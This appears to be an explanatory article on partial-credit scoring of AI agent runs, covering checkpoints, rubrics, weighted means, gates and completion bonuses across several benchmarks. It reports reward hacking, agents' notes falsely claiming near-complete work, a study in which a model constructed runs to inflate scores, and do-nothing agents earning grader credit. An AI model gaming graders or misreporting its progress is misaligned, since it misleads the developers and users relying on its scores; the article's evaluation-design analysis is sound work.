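# Partial credit for unfinished agent work: checkpoints, rubrics and test fractions

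## What partial credit measures and why long tasks call for it

Partial credit is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a task an AI agent completed. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or files. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, also called a rollout or trajectory. Many runs leave the task unfinished because the agent stops too early, repeats the same steps or runs out of time. The strictest way to score runs is binary completion, which gives 1 to a run that did everything the task required and 0 to every other run.

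Agents now attempt tasks long enough for partial credit to matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in this update, the strongest agents finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent can get most parts of a week-long task right and still fail the task.

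### Final states and the two uses of a score

An agent's closing message is poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by reporting that it has booked a flight, though success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The final state of a run is the files, records and settings it leaves behind. Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers hadn't thought of.

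People use scores to compare agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and to train an agent through reinforcement learning. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, the model in training attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure uses the score to adjust the model's weights so that successful strategies become more likely. The model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next step, is called the policy, and the number that training raises is called the reward. The same task and grader can be used for both benchmarks and training. An employee of one company that builds tasks and graders estimated that demand for training is perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks.

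A policy learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be what its designers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Loopholes also make benchmarks less reliable. NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

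### Three schemes and the formula they share

One way to give partial credit is to use checkpoints, also called milestones or subtasks. A checkpoint is an intermediate result that a grader, usually a program, checks for. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a real desktop computer, has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that a run satisfies, while binary accuracy counts only the tasks on which every checkpoint passes.

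Partial credit is easier to set up for software tasks, because programmers write tests anyway. The test share, often called the pass rate, is the number of tests passed divided by the number counted. NL2Repo-Bench, which asks agents to write whole code repositories, uses this measure. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), in its review of long-task benchmarks, gives 40.2% as the best reported mean test share on NL2Repo-Bench.

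When no program can check the work, a scorer can use a rubric, which is a list of weighted written criteria for one task. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether the run meets each criterion. The schemes developed in parallel. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) traces checkpoint scoring to benchmarks such as AgentBoard, which used hand-specified subgoals and reported a progress rate, and WebCanvas, which scores key states that an agent reaches on the web. Mind2Web 2 arranged rubric criteria in trees and had judge agents apply them to the results of long web searches. Many scorers mix the schemes. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, programs do most of the checking, but model judgments supply 11.53% of the total score.

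All of these come down to a weighted mean. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of 46 long tasks at the command line, write it out for their subtasks:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each r is the run's score on one item, from 0 to 1, and each w is that item's weight, which cannot be negative. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1. For a test share, every test has weight 1 and every r is 0 or 1, so R is the fraction of tests passed. For a rubric, the judge supplies the r's and the rubric's author sets the w's.

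A single item can earn partial credit. When a task is to reproduce a published figure, Li and colleagues can give full marks for a result within a tolerance and reduce the credit linearly to 0 as the error grows. For a game, they may count the fraction of levels won. They weight items equally by default but give the final goal more weight where a task needs it.

A simple invented task makes the formula concrete. An agent has to file an expense claim for a business trip, and the scorer checks five things of equal weight: that the agent

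1. logged in to the expense system,
2. created a claim,
3. entered the right amount,
4. attached the right receipts,
5. submitted the claim.

Each is worth 0.2, so an agent that does everything except submit gets 0.8, whereas it would get 0 under binary completion. The task is similar to real ones. Barber and Denain list expense reports among the office work that model developers now train on, and *OSWORLD 2.0* contains a much harder version, in which one run took 493 steps across five applications.

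### What binary completion hides on a long task

Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, about the average in *OSWORLD 2.0*, and an agent passes each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The expected partial score is 0.95, but the chance of completing the task by passing all 27 is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. Most failed runs miss only one or two checkpoints. Across all runs, the agent misses exactly one checkpoint about 36% of the time and two or fewer about 85% of the time.

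The same agent would complete the five-checkpoint expense claim 77% of the time, so its completion rate can fall from 77% to 25% even though it is no worse at any single part of the work. The table gives the same calculation for other pass rates.

| Chance of passing each checkpoint (also the expected partial score) | Completes 5 checkpoints | Completes 27 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | practically never |
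| 0.80 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 25% |
| 0.975 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 76% |

The case for partial credit is strongest in the upper rows. An agent that passes four fifths of the checkpoints is much better than one that passes half, yet on a hundred tasks of 27 checkpoints each, both would most likely complete none. Ten of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested on the original *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* completed none of its tasks in full, so binary completion ties all ten for last place. Binary scoring can also hinder training. Common algorithms improve a policy by comparing several attempts at one task, as Barber and Denain explain, and if every attempt scores 0, the scores don't show which attempts were better.

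Lower in the table, where agents are already fairly reliable, binary completion is the more sensitive measure. Going from 0.95 to 0.975 doubles the completion rate but moves the partial score by only two and a half points, a change that noise can easily hide. Current models are often somewhere in between. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* that the leading model on the successor benchmark has a mean score of 0.69 and fully completes 42.9% of tasks.

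### What the calculation leaves out

Peng and colleagues treat this sort of calculation as a null model to compare real results against. It makes three assumptions that don't hold in real runs: the chance of success is the same at every stage, failures are independent, and an agent never recovers from one.

Early mistakes make later work harder. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, an experiment in which agents fixed a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures among agents building on their own changes, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the correct version. But an agent that repairs an error before the end loses nothing if the scorer looks only at the final state. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, recovery and repair together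 took up less than 7% of the agents' activity.

Dependence between checkpoints affects how often an agent completes the task, even if every pass rate stays at 0.95. If all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, the agent completes the task 95% of the time. But the average run misses 1.35 checkpoints, so the failures could also be spread so that every run misses at least one, and the agent would never complete the task. The mean partial score is 0.95 in both cases, so it gives very little idea of how often an agent finishes.

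Checkpoints can also form a chain, as when an agent must log in before it can create a claim. If the agent can attempt each of the 27 checkpoints only after passing the one before, and passes each one it attempts 95% of the time, it still completes 25% of runs. But its expected partial score drops from 0.95 with independent checkpoints to about 0.53, because an early failure also rules out credit for every later checkpoint. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings in a code base with a migration in which a database change must come before changes to the storage code, the interface and the client. An agent could be equally good at the individual steps of both jobs and get quite different partial scores.

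### Work done, usefulness and closeness to completion

People read a partial score in at least three ways: as the amount of work done, as the usefulness of the result to whoever wanted it, and as closeness to completion. Four possible runs of the expense claim task show how much these can differ.

| What the agent did | Checkpoints passed | Partial score | What the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared a correct claim, did not submit it | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | A draft that needs one click |
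| Submitted a claim with the wrong amount | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.8 | A false claim with the finance department |
| Submitted an empty claim | 1, 2, 5 | 0.6 | A claim to withdraw |
| Found the receipts, worked out the total, ran out of time before logging in | none | 0 | A folder of receipts and a correct total |

The unsent draft and the false claim have the same score, but the user would much prefer the draft. With the false claim, the user has to notice the mistake and undo it, and might well have been happier with nothing. Changing the weights does not really fix this. In a weighted mean with no negative weights, passing one more checkpoint can never lower the score, so submitting the claim can only help, even if it is false. To account for harm, the scorer has to add something to the formula, such as a gate, which is a rule that withholds credit unless a named condition holds.

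The argument for partial credit in Anthropic's guide has the same difficulty. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Anthropic calls this agent "meaningfully better" than one that fails immediately. That is plainly right for a developer, who has only one part of the agent to fix, but the customer still has no refund.

The score is also only a rough measure of work. Equal weights make logging in worth as much as finding the right receipts, even though finding them takes most of the effort. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* run, the agent read the reimbursement policy, searched the inbox, checked receipts against bank charges and assembled the attachments before it began to fill in the new claim at step 290 of 493. Had the run stopped at step 280, the five invented checkpoints would have credited only the login. The run finished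 and scored 0.76 on the benchmark's own checkpoints, with a wrong location in the daily-allowance entries and some images missing from the attachments. *OSWORLD 2.0* calls these discrepancies minor, though a finance department might disagree.

Li and colleagues count scores from 0.75 up to 0.95 on the original benchmark as near-misses, and describe many of these runs as failing at the last few steps or checks. But a failed check can come from a much earlier mistake. Peng and colleagues similarly note that an error can surface in a different stage from the one where it began. An agent that misread the travel policy at the outset might fail only the checkpoint for the amount, and fixing that could mean going through every receipt again.

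A developer reading benchmark results can open the runs and discount a score that looks odd, but a training procedure uses every score as given. If the scores in the table were the reward, a policy would learn to prefer submitting an empty claim, which scores 0.6, to finding the right receipts and running out of time, which scores 0.

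## Writing checkpoints and checking them

The run that found the right receipts scored 0 because the five invented checkpoints follow the screens of the expense system, and the agent never got past the login screen. A better list starts from the results the user needs. For each result, the author decides what evidence would prove it and writes a check for that evidence.

Three benchmarks make these decisions differently. *OSWORLD 2.0* inspects the files, applications and web services as the agent left them. Li and colleagues do much the same for command-line work in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, but they hide most of the scored test cases. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, introduce DeepRed, a set of ten hacking contests in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden string. A model reads the record of the run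 and marks which milestones from a published solution the agent reached.

| | *OSWORLD 2.0* | *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | DeepRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the checkpoints | Annotators who designed the task | Task authors, with a reference solution or simulator | Published solutions |
| Evidence | Final state | Final state, including move logs for games | Record of commands and output |
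| Order | Any | Any | One route, start to finish |
| Credit | Weighted checkpoints, yes-or-no where a model judges | Yes-or-no, graded, or averaged over repeated episodes | Yes-or-no, then added up |
| Who decides | Programs, with judges for 11.53% of the score | Programs | A model, working from a summary |

### Choosing the results

Peng and colleagues recommend defining each stage by an acceptance condition, which must be true for the stage to count as done, rather than by a number of turns or tool calls. Their stages for a software change include finding the bug, changing the data model and passing the integration tests.

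A model can draft a task's checkpoints. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training agents to use computers, describes a planning agent that reads the user's request and the code of the existing final check. The agent works out which parts of the task depend on which, and pairs each intermediate goal with a check on an observable result. For example, it splits one office task into a record update, then a report, then a searchable PDF. Someone should still review the draft, because when *OSWORLD 2.0* used a model to propose whole tasks, the designs repeatedly failed to allow for other valid solutions.

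For the expense claim, a revised list might look like this.

| Result | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the right receipts | Files in a trip folder | A program compares them with the known set |
| Every line has the right amount | The claim in the expense database | A program compares each amount with its receipt |
| The claim explains the purpose of the trip | A text field in the claim | A judge answers one yes-or-no question |
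| The finance department has the claim | The claim's status | A program reads the status |

Logging in and creating a claim no longer have their own checkpoints, because a claim can't contain a correct amount unless the agent has done both. The run that timed out before logging in now gets credit for the receipts.

The trip folder exists only to give the first check something to read, so the instruction has to ask for it. Anthropic warns that an agent can fail through no fault of its own if a task asks for a script without naming a file path and the tests look for it at a particular path. The evidence also has to prove the whole result. In an example from *OSWORLD 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a check that looks only at the waypoints would also accept a driving route.

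### Final state or record of steps

The main advantage of checking the final state is that the agent can reach it by any route. In τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the designers run a reference sequence of tool calls to produce a target state. An agent succeeds if it ends in an equivalent state, even if it made different calls. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which describes this method, also notes that a single check at the end overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

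A final-state check also misses work that the agent did and later undid. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, handle this by keeping two numbers for each step t of a run:

current progress P(t) = subgoals that hold after step t / all subgoals

attained progress = the highest value of P up to step t

If an agent enters the right amount and later overwrites it, current progress falls but attained progress doesn't. The user is left with an incorrect claim, so a score for usefulness should use current progress. A developer would want both measures, because the gap between them shows that the agent could do the work but failed to preserve it.

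How often this matters probably varies a lot between tasks. Gan and colleagues examined 40 failed runs that had used up their action budget. Attained progress averaged 56.2%, and eight runs had reached at least 80%. None had ever reached 100%, so no agent in that sample had finished the whole task and then spoiled it.

Some achievements leave no trace in the final state. In a hacking contest, for example, much of the work is finding things out, such as which service a machine runs or what a password is. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore judge checkpoints from the record of commands and output. They define each checkpoint by what the agent achieved, such as recovering credentials or getting a first shell (a command line on the target machine), and let it use any tool.

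Checkpoints can easily end up crediting activity instead of completed work. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) records when a coding agent first reads a file relevant to the task, when it first writes to one and when it has written to all of them. The paper uses these events as a timeline of the run, which seems fine, but they would make poor checkpoints because an agent could reach all three by opening every likely file and changing a line in each. *AgentLens* (2026) scores the conduct of a coding run out of 100, with up to 65 points depending on whether the run moves forward through its stages and how it spreads them over time. Such a score may help to tell a sound solution from a lucky one, but it doesn't measure how much of the task the agent completed.

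The notes an agent writes during a run are no better as evidence than its closing message. Gan and colleagues reviewed 102 failed runs in their best-performing setting, and the agent claimed at least 80% completion in 18 of them and 100% in seven. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report and stopped without running the report, but its notes recorded substantial progress. The reviewers used such notes only to decide where to look, and never let them override the state of the website or the screenshots.

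Several games in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* combine a record of the agent's steps with a check of the outcome. The agent's moves go into a log, which the grader replays in a fresh copy of the game to see how far the agent got. The agent gets credit only for what the moves achieve.

### Fixed order or any order

A fixed list of checkpoints suits DeepRed because, according to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, each of its ten challenges has a single solution path. The number of checkpoints passed therefore measures how far along that path the agent got.

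On most other tasks, a fixed list penalises valid alternatives. Suppose a published solution goes from a web flaw to a password, then to an ordinary user account, and then to full control of the machine. An agent that finds a flaw giving it full control at once has completed the task, but it fails the checkpoints for the password and the user account. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same criticism of evaluators that compare a run with one reference path. Published solutions make the problem worse because they may describe one of several routes or compress several actions into a sentence. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no alternative routes in the runs they reviewed by hand. They advise writing a separate list for each route when a challenge has several.

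*AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark for phone agents, allows both ordered and unordered milestones. A model reads the record of the agent's run about ten actions at a time. It looks for ordered milestones one by one. When it finds one, it starts looking for the next after that step; otherwise, it looks for the same milestone in the next stretch of the record. For an unordered group, it looks for all the members at once. The ordered search is simple, but an agent that reaches the third milestone before the second can lose credit for the third, because the search has already gone past it. And if the model misses a milestone the agent reached, it searches the rest of the record for that milestone and never gets to the later ones.

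*OSWORLD 2.0* avoids these problems by comparing the final state with every checkpoint, regardless of order. Some tasks do require a particular order, such as getting approval before making a payment. A final-state check can often verify that order by comparing two timestamps.

### Yes-or-no or graded credit

Yes-or-no checks are the easiest to write and to dispute. Li and colleagues use them for conditions such as whether a service answers on the expected port. They use graded checks for quantities, such as the fraction of unseen examples on which an agent's program agrees with the reference. Their third type of check averages the result over repeated episodes, so that one lucky win counts for little.

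A graded check has to measure everything that could go wrong, or it rewards agents for changing too much. An *OSWORLD 2.0* task asks the agent to black out every spider in a 19-second video of a game and leave the rest alone. If the check measured only how much of each spider was covered, a black screen would get full marks, so the grader also penalises changes to the background. One run scored 0.69. At about 8.5 seconds it put a box on the wrong side of the picture and earned nothing for that checkpoint, and elsewhere it used a box that covered roughly 30% of the frame.

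Graded credit can also change the agent's goal. In the chess task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the agent plays against a superhuman program, and its score depends on how long it survives before checkmate. This scoring separates weak players from very weak ones, which a check for winning could hardly do, but it also rewards stalling as much as playing well.

Li and colleagues give little weight to the checks that an agent can see, which cover command-line behaviour, file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the credit comes from hidden cases that the grader generates, with renamed fields, missing values, added noise or rotated images. An agent that writes the visible answers straight into its program therefore gets a low score.

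The hidden cases may not be fair. Every official solution has to score 1.0 on them, which proves that a program can pass them. But whoever wrote the official solution could know what the hidden cases contained, so its score doesn't prove that someone who had read only the instruction would have known to prepare for a renamed field.

### Program or judge

Programs are cheap to run and give the same answer every time, and Anthropic recommends them wherever they are adequate. They tend to err by being too strict. Gan and colleagues reviewed failed runs by hand and found that the automatic check had rejected between 9 and 14 successful runs out of 165 in each of four settings, or 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Typical causes were a correct answer in the wrong format and a successful change that the rule missed. Anthropic mentions a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was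 96.124991…. Tolerances and looser text matching fix many such cases.

Questions such as whether an email suits its occasion need a judge. *OSWORLD 2.0* limits judges to objective yes-or-no questions and to no more than half of the score on any task. To test them, its developers compared the judges' decisions with human labels on three states from each of 20 tasks. Four models agreed with the humans on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints, and were generally more reliable on text than on images.

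In DeepRed, the record of a run can be too long for a model to read in one go, so one model summarises it and another decides from the summary which checkpoints the agent passed. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two human raters label each of 60 records and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 between the human raters and 0.72 between the humans and the best pair of models, which used Gemini 3 Flash for the summary and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the verdict.

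The judges' kappas depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote them, all four judges had kappas below zero. Yet Grok was a good judge, with a kappa of 0.71, when Gemini wrote the summaries. A scorer who uses this method should therefore test the summariser and the judge together. The kappas are not comparable with the percentages from *OSWORLD 2.0*, which include chance agreement.

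The method saves a lot of labour. A human rater needed several hours per record at first and just under one hour with practice, while the models need a few minutes. But security experts still have to write the checkpoints and confirm that they make sense.

Each check should be run on a few known states before any agent attempts the task. A reference solution should pass every check, and the untouched starting state should fail every check for a change the agent is meant to make. *Interlock* (2026) enforces the second rule when scoring. It assesses each criterion at both the start and the end, and drops any criterion whose required change was already in place at the start. It keeps criteria for things the agent must leave alone, although an agent that does nothing will pass those too.

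### How many checkpoints, and how large

The median *OSWORLD 2.0* task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours and each task has about 27 checkpoints, so there is very roughly one checkpoint for every three and a half minutes of human work. Li and colleagues use a small set of subtasks, each of which can take an agent anywhere from minutes to hours. Neither spacing is obviously right. With five equal yes-or-no checkpoints, a score can only move in steps of 0.2, and two runs that differ by an hour's work may get the same score.

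More checkpoints give a finer score, but each added check gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each check rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. With 27 checks, a flawless run would get less than full marks about 24% of the time, though its expected partial score would be 0.99.

The number of checkpoints for a result also implicitly sets its weight. If all checkpoints count equally and the author writes eight for the attachments and one for the amount, the attachments count eight times as much as the amount. A reasonable rule is to give a result its own checkpoint if an agent could plausibly get it wrong while getting the neighbouring results right, and somebody would care about the error. Adding checkpoints for steps that nearly every run passes mostly raises all the scores.

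### When one failure costs several checkpoints

Checkpoints often fail together because they depend on the same information. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent fills in a purchase order while its manager keeps sending messages. In a late message, the manager raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. If each line of the order had its own checkpoint, an agent that missed this message could fail the checkpoint for every hardware line.

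Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for. Someone correcting the form has to fix every line, so the repeated penalty reflects real inconvenience. For a developer, the repeated penalty makes one oversight look like general incompetence. To count the mistake once, the author can write one checkpoint for applying the new rule and limit the checks on individual lines to what the message didn't affect, such as quantities. Similarly, a check on a total can compare it with the sum of the lines above it, so that one wrong line doesn't also make the total count as wrong.

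When each checkpoint depends on the one before it, it is harder to tell which stage an agent struggles with. Suppose an agent attempting the record update, report and PDF from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* completes the update half the time, and completes each later stage 90% of the time when it reaches it. Its chances of earning the three checkpoints are 0.50, 0.45 and about 0.41, for an average score of 0.45. These scores make the agent look weak at all three stages, though it struggles only with the first.

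Peng and colleagues propose starting the agent at each stage from a prepared state, with the earlier stages already complete and a fixed budget, history and body of information. This would give 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90. It requires many more runs, plus the work of preparing the states. The figures may also overstate the agent's ability, because a prepared state is often cleaner than one the agent would have produced itself. The NorthCUA system uses a related method to collect successful runs. Whenever a check passes, it saves the workspace and the agent's context, then tries several continuations from that point.

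Some scorers want the opposite and deliberately let a failure spread. *Interlock* multiplies the result of each criterion by the credit for everything it depends on:

cᵢ = mᵢ × (the product of cⱼ over every j that i depends on)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the judge finds criterion i satisfied and 0 if not, and cᵢ is the credit the criterion receives. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of 102 long research questions, applies the same principle to the conclusions in an answer. A conclusion gets credit only if everything it rests on is also correct, so a correct conclusion that the answer doesn't support gets none. An error in one line of argument doesn't reduce the credit for separate lines.

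The rule considerably improves the scoring of the original expense claim. If credit for submission depends on the right amount and the right receipts, the correct but unsent draft keeps its 0.8. The false claim drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and the empty claim from 0.6 to 0.4, because neither gets credit for submission any more. Submitting a false claim now neither raises nor lowers the agent's score.

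## Combining checkpoints so that easy ones do not carry the score

*Interlock*'s rule determines how much credit each checkpoint gets. The scorer must still combine those credits into one number, and three runs of the original expense claim, with its five equal checkpoints, show why the choice of combining rule matters.

- Run A logs in, creates a claim and stops to ask the user a question.
- Run B logs in, creates a claim and submits it with the wrong amount and the wrong receipts.
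- Run C does everything except submit the claim.

The plain mean gives the three runs 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Run B scores higher than Run A even though Run B left a false claim with the finance department, while Run A did no harm and may have had a good reason to ask. Logging in and creating a claim account for all of Run A's score and two thirds of Run B's.

### Where easy credit comes from

Some partial credit is for the opening steps of a task, which the agent has at least carried out. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that agents in their hacking contests frequently scout the machine or find a password without completing the challenge.

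Other checks pass when an agent does nothing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a demonstration in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-Bench, more than GPT-4o, because the grader accepts any matching result, however the agent reached it. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) checked for this problem on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. A do-nothing agent gets 0 on 45 of them because it fails a mandatory requirement. On the other five, it could score between 0.67 and 0.90 if a judge accepted every criterion the judge was given. Rupawalla did not run the judge on these five, so the real scores could be much lower.

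Free credit can also come from the formula itself. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, a suite of 300 agent tasks, use

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), with α + β = 1

Robustness is the share of tools with a deliberately injected error that the agent later got to work, and it is 1 if no tool had an error. Ye and colleagues injected no errors in their main comparison, so a run that completed nothing but broke no safety rule would have scored β. This hardly affects the ranking of models, which stayed much the same when Ye and colleagues varied α between 0.5 and 1. But it makes every safe, incomplete run look better than its completion score alone would.

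An agent can also pass a checkpoint and then undo the work. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) measured how much this could raise a score. They had a language model try to construct runs that ended with exactly the same goals satisfied as an honest partial run, so any extra credit was unearned. It succeeded on 15 of 18 test tasks. A scorer that credits the best state ever reached gave the constructed runs 0.252 more on average than the honest ones. A scorer that reads only the final state gave them nothing extra, because the pairs were matched on the goals satisfied at the end. Two model judges gave average gains of 0.022 and 0.017 on the same runs, and 0.069 and 0.048 when the language model targeted each judge specifically.

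The attacker had instructions to look for such runs, so these figures show how much an agent could gain, not how often agents do this unprompted. They are still a good reason to leave attained progress out of the score.

The way steps are grouped also affects the score. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web research, divides each checkpoint into smaller evaluation steps and reports three partial scores. Suppose one easy checkpoint has eight steps, all correct, and one hard checkpoint has two steps, one of them correct. Pooling all ten steps gives a score of 90%, while averaging the two checkpoint scores gives 75%.

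| Partial score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checkpoints with every step correct | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Share of steps correct within each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | (1 + 0.5)/2 | 0.75 |
| Share of all steps correct | 9/10 | 0.90 |

The last measure gives more weight to checkpoints with more steps. This makes sense if the extra steps reflect extra difficulty, but easy work may just be easier to break into steps.

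### Changing the weights

The obvious remedy is to give the important checkpoints more weight. We can treat the correct amount and the submission as critical, since the user gets no reimbursement if the claim isn't submitted and the wrong reimbursement if the amount is wrong. If these two checkpoints each have weight 3 and the other three each have weight 1, the total weight is 9. Run A then scores 2/9 (0.22), Run B scores 5/9 (0.56) and Run C scores 6/9 (0.67).

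Logging in and creating a claim are now worth 0.22 together instead of 0.4, but Run B's lead over Run A has grown from 0.2 to 0.33. A weighted mean gives the same credit for submission whether the claim is right or wrong, so increasing the weight on submission also increases the credit for submitting a false claim. Putting the extra weight on the amount checkpoint alone shrinks Run B's lead to 0.14, but then submitting a correct claim also adds only 0.14.

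Li and colleagues can put extra weight on the final goal with less risk, because many of their final checks test whether the agent's program or data are correct, while a checkpoint for submission only shows that the agent submitted something.

### A bonus for finishing

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built a simulated software company with 175 office and programming tasks. Their rule reserves half the credit for runs that complete everything:

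S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

S_full is the run's score under binary completion. The stated aim is to credit partial progress while "strongly incentivizing full task completion". Runs A, B and C get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a complete run gets 1. The last step is now worth 0.6, three times as much as under the plain mean. Run B still scores higher than Run A, but its false submission adds only 0.1.

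The best model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, which completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a mean partial score of 39.3%. Because the scoring rule is linear, the model's average share of the points was 2 × 39.3 − 30.3, or about 48%. On the tasks it failed, it must have earned about 26% of the points on average. GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks and had a mean score of 16.7%, so by the same calculation it earned about 18% of the points on the tasks it failed.

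A reader who sees only the blended score can't tell how many tasks the agent finished. A mean of 0.4 could come from an agent that completes 40% of its tasks and earns nothing on the rest, or from one that earns 80% of the points on every task and never finishes one. A later implementation, Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, reports the pass-or-fail result and the share of checkpoints separately. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, also reports a weighted mean beside the share of tasks fully passed. Reporting both numbers seems clearly better for a benchmark. The case for blending is stronger in training, where the algorithm usually needs a single reward.

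### Gates on missing work

A gate goes further than a bonus and withholds all credit until the critical parts are done. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) calls its version "gate-then-average". In its rubric trees, each criterion can have smaller criteria, its children, beneath it. The score of a criterion with children is

- 0, if any critical child scores below 1;
- the mean of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1 and there are non-critical ones;
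- 1, if every critical child scores 1 and there are no others.

*Mind2Web 2* leaves critical children out of the average. It treats them as basic constraints that must hold before partial credit means anything, so passing them earns nothing by itself. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses the same formula.

If the amount and the submission are critical, Runs A, B and C all score 0 and the last step is worth 1. The gate removes the easy credit, but also the credit for finding the right receipts and entering the right amount.

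Easy checkpoints can still inflate the score of a run that passes the gate. An agent that submits a claim with the right amount but the wrong receipts gets the mean of three non-critical checkpoints: logging in, creating a claim and attaching the receipts. It had to pass the first two to submit anything, so it scores at least 0.67. The author should leave such checkpoints out of the average.

A gate removes less partial credit when it is lower in the tree. One *Mind2Web 2* task asks for five pieces of furniture. The wardrobe scores 1 only if it meets every requirement, but a wardrobe that fails doesn't affect the credit for the other four pieces. An expense claim with five lines could work the same way, with each line scoring 1 only if both its amount and its receipt are right. An agent that gets three lines right would earn 0.6 for that part of the task and no credit for logging in.

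A strict gate can hide partial progress. In *Bank-World*, failing any mandatory requirement sets the whole reward to 0. Of 1,600 attempts by four models, 658 got full marks, 812 got 0 and only 130 got anything in between, so in practice the partial-credit score is close to binary completion.

Those zeros cover very different runs. On the tasks where the agent gets a single instruction, Rupawalla counts 173 runs that reached the right main decision but left required actions undone, and 212 that failed on both, all of which scored 0. In another task, GPT-6.1 Sol paid off a truck loan with exactly the right amount, but in five of its eight runs that amount was $20.47 below the approved payment, and the model did not ask for a new approval. Those runs also scored 0. A bank might well insist on such strict scoring, but a developer would want to know that the model had worked out the payoff correctly,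 and has to look at the results for individual criteria to find out.

### A softer gate

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, adopted the rubric trees of *Mind2Web 2* but rejected its gate because it often gave 0 to meaningful progress. In their example, an agent has to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. It adds the circle but puts it in the wrong place and leaves a related diagram unchanged. The gate would give this attempt nothing. Where a criterion has both critical and non-critical children, they use

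score = max(0, crit − 0.3 × (1 − non))

Here crit is the mean score of the critical children and non is the mean score of the others. If the children are all critical or all non-critical, the parent's score is the plain mean of their scores.

The non-critical criteria can therefore only reduce a score, by at most 0.3. This suits slide editing, where a rubric may check that the agent left the other slides alone. An untouched file passes that check, so a plain mean would give it credit, but this rule gives it 0 because crit is 0.

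This scoring works less well for the expense claim. Run A passes neither critical checkpoint and gets 0. Run B passes one of the two, by submitting, and misses one of three non-critical checkpoints, so it gets 0.5 − 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.4. Run C gets 0.5. Run B, which submitted a false claim, now scores 0.4 more than Run A, which stopped honestly. That is twice the margin under the plain mean. A half-right edit to a slide is usually progress, and the user can see what is missing, but the value of submitting a claim depends on whether the claim is right.

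Gandhi and colleagues also checked whether their partial scores match human judgement. For 30 tasks, annotators made files with no progress, some progress, significant progress or a perfect result, which were then scored with the rubrics. Scores were in the expected range for all the files with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but for only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. The scores still ranked the files well overall, with a Kendall correlation of 0.77 (1 means identical order). Scores in the middle of the scale are good enough to put runs in rough order, but too imprecise for the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 to mean much.

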